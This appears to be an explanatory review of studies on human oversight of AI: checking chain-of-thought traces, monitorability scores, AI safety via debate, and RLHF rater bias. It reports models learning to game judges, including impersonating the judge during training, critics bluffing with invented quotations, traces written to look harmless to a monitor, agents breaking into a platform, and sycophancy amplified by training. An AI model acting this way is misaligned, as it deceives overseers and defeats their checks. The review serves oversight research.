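Readers were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other faults. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice a gap, the reader has to know what should have been there. The seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test of peer review were also omissions.

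Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in traces that six models had written without tampering. Roughly 56–68% of the traces had missing steps. Some of these omissions were probably harmless, because people also leave out steps that are too obvious to state.

When the reasoning contained confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it contained hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". These figures seem to include sound traces as well as faulty ones, so confident wording may have made readers less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. It didn't raise the trust they reported.

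People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Agreement may stop people from checking, but participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing a fault could instead have put them off the verdict. Park and colleagues don't claim to know which came first. People who missed a fault trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound trace, with average ratings of 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Ratings from those who noticed the fault averaged 2.0.

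### Clearer formats, and formats that only feel clearer

Designers might make traces easier to check by organising them better. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error.

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarm rate | Chosen as favourite |
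|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One of several chains, with a score for how far they agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

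People liked the plan format most, but they found errors in it no more often than in a direct answer. They also wrongly objected to sound plans more than twice as often as to plain reasoning. The structure seems to have made the reasoning more appealing but no easier to check.

The exact ranking is less certain. Lim and colleagues recruited participants through class announcements, and each format received only about 50 judgements, split between sound and faulty traces. On one of the three sets of problems, they could plant errors in only two of the formats, so the formats weren't all tested the same way. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, which probably made errors easier to spot than they would be in a single trace.

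The plain traces in this experiment were also short, with around four steps. A reasoning model's raw output can run to a hundred steps or more, with false starts and repetition. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate different versions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Participants rated the raw traces 3.5 out of 5 for how understandable they were, and short summaries 4.6. They also found the raw traces far more mentally demanding.

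Participants gave ratings but didn't look for errors, so the better scores don't show that summaries make checking more accurate. A summary might feel clearer because it leaves out the passage where the model went wrong.

A more ambitious approach is to have software search the trace for errors before a person checks it. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users what made raw traces hard to check. The users complained about length, abrupt jumps and corrections that made it difficult to connect a conclusion to its premises. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which checks factual claims against web searches, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, and draws lines from suspected errors to the steps they affect. A maths student used it to follow a 97-step calculation back to the point where the model had borrowed from the thousands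 column without reducing the digit.

Sixteen people tried the tool and gave it an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They all used the tool, so the study doesn't show whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text. The tool caught 80% of the errors in a set of 13 traces, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. Users had less to read but still needed enough knowledge to dismiss about seven warnings in ten.

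### When programmers read the trace

In these experiments, researchers showed people a trace and asked them to judge it, but people at work can ignore traces. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 software engineers and students about the reasoning that coding agents display, and interviewed four of them.

The engineers valued having the reasoning available, but many didn't think it was worth reading while the agent's output looked right. "I get too lazy to read everything," one wrote. Others complained about unfamiliar jargon, circular reasoning, and an agent that seemed to be "talking to itself". One engineer said the text made his experience worse when the code was correct, but became important when the code had errors.

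That habit saves time, but it means the trace mostly helps engineers diagnose problems they have already noticed. If the code looks right but contains a flaw, they never take the first of the three steps in a check, even if the trace clearly reveals the flaw. Engineers also use the trace to work out what led the model to do something, which Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests people are bad at. Unlike the participants in that experiment, though, engineers can change the prompt or the code and see whether the problem goes away.

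The survey was small, and most respondents came from one company. They also described their habits from memory, so the survey can't establish how often engineers skip a trace that would have revealed a problem.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

Developers want to know whether a new model's traces are becoming harder to read before anyone depends on them. Emmons and colleagues propose two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the text without help. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

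Their examples use a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, for which the model correctly answers 5:

| What the model writes before answering | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| A full explanation using the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| A full explanation in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
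| Only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story in which clouds and a bird supply the numbers | 2 | 2 |

The scores cover only hard problems that the model answered correctly. On easy problems the model may not need the chain of thought, and when a model fails, its confused writing may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of openness. Detours don't lower the scores. A trace that gives the correct reasoning and then a wrong argument from an invented "law of triangles" still scores 4 on both, because it contains the necessary reasoning. The scores don't measure whether a reader would know which argument to believe.

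Reading thousands of traces would take people too long, so a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the scores. Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues treat readability by an unaided person as a lower bound on how well a model can be monitored. If an ordinary reader can follow the text, a more capable one should be able to as well. But German reasoning that scores 0 with an English speaker might be perfectly clear to another AI model. A falling score would therefore warn developers early, possibly before automated monitors had any trouble.

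The argument works for the definition but less well for the measured scores. A model can fill a gap in the reasoning without detecting that a person would get stuck there, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model's abilities affect which steps it treats as skippable. The scores fell when they scrambled traces or removed passages. That is a sensible test of the scoring, but it doesn't show that people could follow the traces that scored 99%. The scores also don't measure faithfulness or resistance to a model that is trying to hide something.

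The 2025 results are also out of date. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought could be monitored when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

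### When a model does the reading

Developers can also have another model read the traces. It can read every one, including those in languages the user doesn't know. This mostly makes it more likely that the traces get checked at all. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

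A model can still overlook what people overlook. Park and colleagues gave six models the same faulty traces, and all of them found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented details. When asked generally to find errors, the models caught 31% of missing steps. When given a description of the possible types of error, they caught 79%, with the same false alarm rate of 20%. When told to look specifically for missing steps, they caught 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The description made the models better at telling good traces from bad, while the narrower instruction mainly made them flag more traces of both kinds. A similar description might help people, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

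Using a model to read traces also introduces risks. A persuasive but biased argument in the trace can mislead it, and it might cooperate with the model it monitors. If developers reward a model for writing traces that satisfy the monitor, the model can learn to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. Even a better reader can't recover a cause of the model's behavior that the trace leaves out, although it may notice suspicious patterns across many traces.

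Developers can measure whether a model's chain of thought helps a monitor by comparing a monitor that sees it with one that sees only the model's actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some version of this comparison, but their methods differ too much to compare results across companies.

### Who gains from seeing the trace

The trace is most useful to someone who understands the subject, already suspects that an answer is wrong, and wants to find the faulty step. None of these studies compared experts with novices at finding planted errors in a trace, so it is unclear how much understanding the subject helps. The engineers' trouble with jargon suggests that it does. Levy and colleagues' finding that technical background made no difference doesn't contradict this, since their task required no technical knowledge.

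A casual user who reads a fluent chain of thought to decide whether to trust an answer gains less. They may well notice a contradiction, but they will probably overlook a missing step and trust the answer as much as if the reasoning were sound. Checking the answer separately, such as by running the code or redoing the sum, is probably a better use of their time.

Outside evaluators stand to gain the most if they can both read the raw trace and run the model. They can then remove a suggestion from the prompt or delete a step and see whether the answer changes, rather than guess at causes from the text. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces, and several companies did so for a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most users see only what the product displays, and if that is a summary, they can't tell what it left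 out.

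## Judging a debate between AI systems

Someone who reads a chain of thought has to find the faulty step alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which a second AI can win by finding that step. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question and attack each other's claims, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. A developer could train the debaters by rewarding whichever one the judge picks.

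Irving and colleagues meant the scheme for questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. If a developer trains one AI to convince a judge, it will learn to say whatever convinces, true or not. In a debate, a false claim also gives the opponent something to expose. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, state the hope more exactly as being that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

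### What the theory asks of the judge

Suppose two AIs disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of the numbers. The first AI states the total and the sum of each half of the list, and the judge confirms that the two halves add up to the total. The second AI picks the half whose sum it thinks is wrong, the first AI splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up, having settled the dispute with ten additions of two numbers each and one lookup.

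The judge in this example needs very little skill but has to use it reliably, getting each small check right and basing the decision on the disputed number rather than on which AI sounds more confident. The theory also makes demands on the debaters, since its guarantees apply only once training has converged, as Kenton and colleagues point out. The judge always rewards the more persuasive answer, and Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, set out to model mathematically when that answer is also accurate.

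The list of numbers is an easy case because the second AI can identify which half is wrong. Suppose instead that the first AI claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The second has run a standard test that proves it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and the judge doesn't know enough mathematics to trust it. The first AI divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false.

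Suppose an AI argues for a conclusion using 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the opposing AI knows which one. If the second AI has to choose a claim for the judge to examine, there is a 99.9% chance that the claim is true and the first AI wins. Every step looks almost certainly right to the judge, although the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a different form of debate intended to stop such arguments from winning.

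### Judges who lack a text, and judges who lack skill

Most early experiments used the short-story test from the first section, in which only the debaters have read the story and the judge has to rely on what they quote. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns between people didn't help judges significantly. Michael and colleagues then found in 2023 that debate did help when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 argued instead.

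The results with AI debaters improved when Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected for more persuasive arguments. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and with judges who had no help:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

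These judges lacked information more than ability. Anyone who reads well can tell whether a quotation supports a claim, and the debaters' job was largely to find the right quotation. But a person overseeing an AI that is better than they are at mathematics may have all the relevant facts and still not understand them.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, using AI models as judges. When only the debaters could see the text a question was about, judges did better with a debate than unaided, but not better than when they read the text themselves. When judge and debaters saw the same mathematics, science or logic problem, debate gave a judge weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

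Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers consider this a low bar because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. So they also let the AI choose its own side. A lone consultant then convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

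### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University tried to create a real gap in expertise by using five judges who couldn't program. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the judges saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. Either two AIs argued about which output was right, or a single consultant argued for one output. The judges could search the web.

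In the first trial, with GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. The group then switched to harder problems and to Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

The group had wanted judges to score low in consultancy, where a single AI argues for an assigned answer, because an experiment about overseeing a much more capable AI needs an AI that can fool the judge when it argues for a wrong answer. The AIs in this experiment couldn't. For example, one piece of code counted the sentences that began with the word "I", so it should have returned 0 for the text "Hello world". The consultant arguing for 1 said that the text met the condition through "a unique, conceptual logic". Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On the harder problems, the AIs arguing for the right answer also made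 many mistakes.

The judges barely searched. When they did, some searched for just a variable name from the code because they couldn't tell it from a term of the programming language. This limits what a non-expert can check, but the experiment didn't test how much that matters, because a judge could often win just by noticing evasive answers. The group abandoned the project in this form and didn't count it as evidence against debate. With only 20 debates, it couldn't have provided much evidence for or against debate.

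### Judges with beliefs of their own

A judge may also already believe the wrong answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could question the AIs.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
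|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points, while consultancy lowered mainstream judges' scores and raised sceptics' scores. As a result, mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics scored 4.7 points higher, though this advantage was not statistically significant. The larger gap for mainstream judges therefore does not show that debate mainly helps people whose views are already sound.

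In consultancy, judges who began with the right answer kept it in only 49% of sessions when the consultant argued against it. Among mainstream judges, the figure was 40%. In debate, an opposing debater gave judges reasons to keep the right answer. Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, though those who were more than 80% sure were still overconfident.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study had 507 participants across five experiments,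 so each row below comes from a much smaller group.

| Who decided | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One person, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People who then discussed the debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then discussed it with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Groups, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
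| Groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Debate corrected many false beliefs and raised single judges' accuracy by 16 points, from below the 50% expected from guessing to 57.6%. Someone who has to stop harmful AI outputs would need to be much more reliable than that.

Voting also helped less than the figures suggest. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people from the debate and discussion experiments rather than running separate voting experiments. Those people individually scored about 61% after the debate, so most of the rise to 65.3% came from reading the debate, and weighting the votes added perhaps four points. Discussion added nothing measurable. People who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, which helps explain why the weighting worked, though only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

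The same debates mostly failed to improve AI judges. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so the larger ones had little to gain, and a persuasive opponent could still talk them out of a right answer. The title's contrast between people and AI is only about who improves, since GPT-5.2 was still right far more often than the people were.

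Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Most of the larger models then became more accurate, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving the most, from 50% to 60%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Groups of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

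### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own work without a critic.

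The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score poorly. They also looked through transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had checked anything itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: without → with debate |
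|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic therefore made the judge better at telling incorrect solutions from correct ones, rather than just more likely to reject any solution.

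Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions have to hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify instead of testimony to summarise. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two. That makes the explanation plausible, but five pairs can't show whether one condition would be enough. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to about 7.

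A case from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* shows what verifying involves. A program had to build a tree (a branching diagram of connected points) whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. For three points the smallest possible total is 5, since the whole tree counts as 3 and each of its two end points as 1, but the program would have accepted a request for 3. Without a critic, the judge went through the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum and gave the request for 3 as a failing case, the judge worked out the sum and rejected the program, without having to know how to build the tree.

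In the second case, a program gave the right answer for every whole number except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that included zero, but filled in that row using a special rule that wasn't in the program. It then approved the program with high confidence. The table looked like verification, but the judge never compared the critic's objection with the code.

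The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics, and debate helped five of eight pairs. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it correctly identified, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Critics probably err on harder questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but the researchers suspect "rubber stamping". The judges' high checking rates don't rule this out, because they come only from correct verdicts.

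A commenter on the post objected that this wasn't really a debate, because the critic was free to agree and had no reason to deceive. The researchers accepted that the format wasn't adversarial. Their experiment therefore shows how a judge can use an honest critic, but gives much less evidence about how a judge would cope with a dishonest one. Removing all the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts of the successful pairs, so nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism.

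### As the debaters pull ahead

Future debaters may be much further ahead of their judges than the ones in these experiments. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies such gaps using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 higher than an opponent should score about 10 of every 11 available points. The study used four games between an overseer and an AI, including a debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap, but success became less likely in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

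The success rates were for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps keep the gap in ability at each check manageable, but they require more checks, any of which can fail. In a hypothetical example, if five checks each succeeded independently 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. If the result carries over to people, a judge whose ability stays fixed while the AI improves will get less and less protection from debate.

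Other evidence complicates this prediction. Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, presumably because the debater defending the right answer improved too. A wider gap in skill between debaters and judge might be harmless as long as both debaters improve equally and the judge can still follow the decisive point. Kenton and colleagues also found that any small advantage over answering unaided was limited to judges who were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Carro's AI judges roughly fit that pattern, but the people in the same study gained more than most of the models did, even though they were probably furthest behind the debaters.

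The size of the gap may also matter less than how good the judge is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to make an AI judge accept their answers to school mathematics problems, with no opponent. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger advantage over the model it was judging was fooled sooner, but it was also the less accurate judge. Across 12 combinations, training fooled more accurate judges less thoroughly, although Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap.

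### Learning what fools the judge

In Wang's experiment, training a small model to win a judge's approval could also make it less accurate. With one of the smaller judges, the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With the most accurate judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even that judge accepted a neatly written solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a judge's approval without being correct. A debater could learn to do this too, and then winning a debate would no longer be evidence that it was telling the truth.

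Human judges also have predictable weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as extra length, technical-sounding language or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers couldn't establish an effect for any single device.

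Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the device. Of those who could, 48% sided with it, compared with 63% of those who couldn't. The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But they wrote the devices into the debaters' instructions, and debaters that trained for a long time against human judges might find something more effective.

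People were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the truthful side always went first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories where it went first may just have been easier. The judges' explanations are more informative. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. The researchers suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence, but they haven't tested them.

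Debate may be a defence against judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using as the judge a weaker Gemini model that had no access to the correct answers. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge approved more and more answers while accuracy fell.

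The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected an answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy because, on real tasks without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

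The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, so the researchers limited each criticism to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default without a restriction like this. A word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers say Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

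Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the first model had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the first model reply brought final accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals useless, but their critics had no training that rewarded bluffing, and a reply helps more when the criticism may be dishonest.

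Another proposal is to replace the single judge with a jury. According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) shows that dishonest debaters can win by exploiting systematic errors, and argues that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same trick, while a different juror may not. The results from Carro and colleagues partly support this, since bigger panels of identical models judged no better than smaller ones, and discussion helped only mixed panels. But the debaters in that study had not trained against any jury, so it is not yet known how well a diverse jury would resist debaters that had.

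### The least a judge needs

Debate doesn't seem to require a judge who could answer the question. The judge of the tree program only had to add 3, 1 and 1. But the judge does have to understand a specific objection well enough to test it, and then test it even when one side has already said confidently what the test would show. The weaker gpt-oss judge did less of the checking itself once a critic had responded, which resembles automation bias in people.

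If the judge can't or won't check the arguments, the remaining protection depends on the debaters. When the critic is free to agree or disagree, a judge who copies its verdict does exactly as well as the critic. This is useful if the critic is honest and capable, but it gives no protection if the critic is trying to deceive. When the two sides must disagree and they argue equally well, a judge who checks nothing can only guess or follow the side with the better style. Debate can therefore make up for a judge's lack of knowledge much better than for a lack of effort.

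Nobody in these studies gave the same debates to people at a range of skill levels, so it is unknown how results change as skill increases. The closest evidence is that people in Carro's study who were less sure beforehand gained about four points more than the others, a difference that could be chance. Elasky and colleagues recommend trying debate on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on it, to find out whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. With human judges, the set should also include deliberately false objections, because a judge who accepts every correct objection may be accepting all objections.

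## Rating answers to train a model

A developer can train debaters on a judge's verdicts, but in most training on human judgement a rater, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model to write more answers like the ones raters pick. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A rater who prefers a wrong answer can affect more people than a user who accepts one, because the rater's mistake goes into the training data. The model may then repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question, including people who know more than the rater did.

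### From a comparison to a trained model

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters compare or rank answers. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, a program that scores any answer in place of the raters. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot until it writes answers that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but depend on the raters just as much.

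Reward models usually follow a formula known as Bradley–Terry, which turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

chance that raters pick A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters pick A 60% of the time, A's score ends up about 0.4 higher than B's. If they pick it 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised formula for the last step. The trained model's chance of writing an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. Developers limit β so that training doesn't change the model too much.

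### Which mistakes average out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can give two answers to a medical question, one right but hedged and the other wrong but certain in tone. Before RLHF, the model gives each answer half the time. In one group of raters, each person picks the right answer 60% of the time, and their errors are random. In another group, the raters prefer confident answers, so each picks the wrong one 60% of the time.

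| | Random slips | Shared taste for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One rater picks the right answer | 60% | 40% |
| A majority of 101 raters picks the right answer | 98% | 2% |
| Model answers correctly after weak training (β = 1) | 60% | 40% |
| Model answers correctly after strong training (β = 5) | 88% | 12% |

Hiring more raters corrects the first group's errors but makes the second group's error more certain. Training then exaggerates any preference in the scores, so a modest preference for confident answers produces a model that is confidently wrong 88% of the time. A developer who measured only agreement couldn't tell the groups apart, because two raters pick the same answer 52% of the time in both groups.

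When raters make random slips, the reward model still scores the right answer higher, but by a smaller margin. If raters who would pick the right answer 90% of the time choose at random on half of their ratings, they pick it only 70% of the time, and that margin shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.8.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could push many raters' judgements in the same direction. They have no data on raters, so this is only a hypothesis. But their point that averaging does not remove such a bias applies to any bias raters share, even if the raters never influence each other.

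### Confidence and agreement in real reward models

Reward models seem to favour confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top one in a standard ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers hedged the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They didn't test human raters, so they can't show how much of this preference came from people.

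This matters because a hedge is a warning that users can notice without expertise. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when researchers added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the system placed the hedges based on its own uncertainty, 13 of 42 were on correct statements and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Hedges therefore help most when they track errors closely, and current models' hedges don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from the models it tested carried no hedge, though this doesn't establish that RLHF is the cause.

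Reward models can also favour agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed got the higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more replies made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This fits their argument that training amplifies a bias already in the scores.

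Raters might reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they haven't tested this. If misconceptions are an important cause, raters who know the subject should also produce less of this bias.

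Developers can remove some biases after the ratings have been collected. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and deleting it greatly reduced the penalty. The same approach worked poorly for agreement with the user, which seems hard to separate from other things the reward model has learned. A preference about wording is probably easier to correct than one about substance.

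### Raters who can't tell which answer is right

A rater may also not know enough to judge an answer. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes identified later.

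These figures are now mostly of historical interest as a test of AI. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. The figures are still useful as evidence about raters. Half an hour of searching barely helped clever outsiders, and even the experts were wrong often enough that nobody should treat a single expert's rating as the truth. The gap between experts and outsiders looks larger on those 198 questions only because the benchmark's creators picked the ones that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong.

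Expertise may hardly matter on easier work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for German restaurant reviews. In the easy task, the labeller chose a topic, such as food or service, and said whether the comment was positive or negative. In the hard task, the labeller also marked the exact words that named the topic. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and scored the models out of 100 against a separate set labelled by two experts. The table gives the results for one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B.

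| Source of labels | Agreement on the hard task | Trained model's score, easy task | Trained model's score, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
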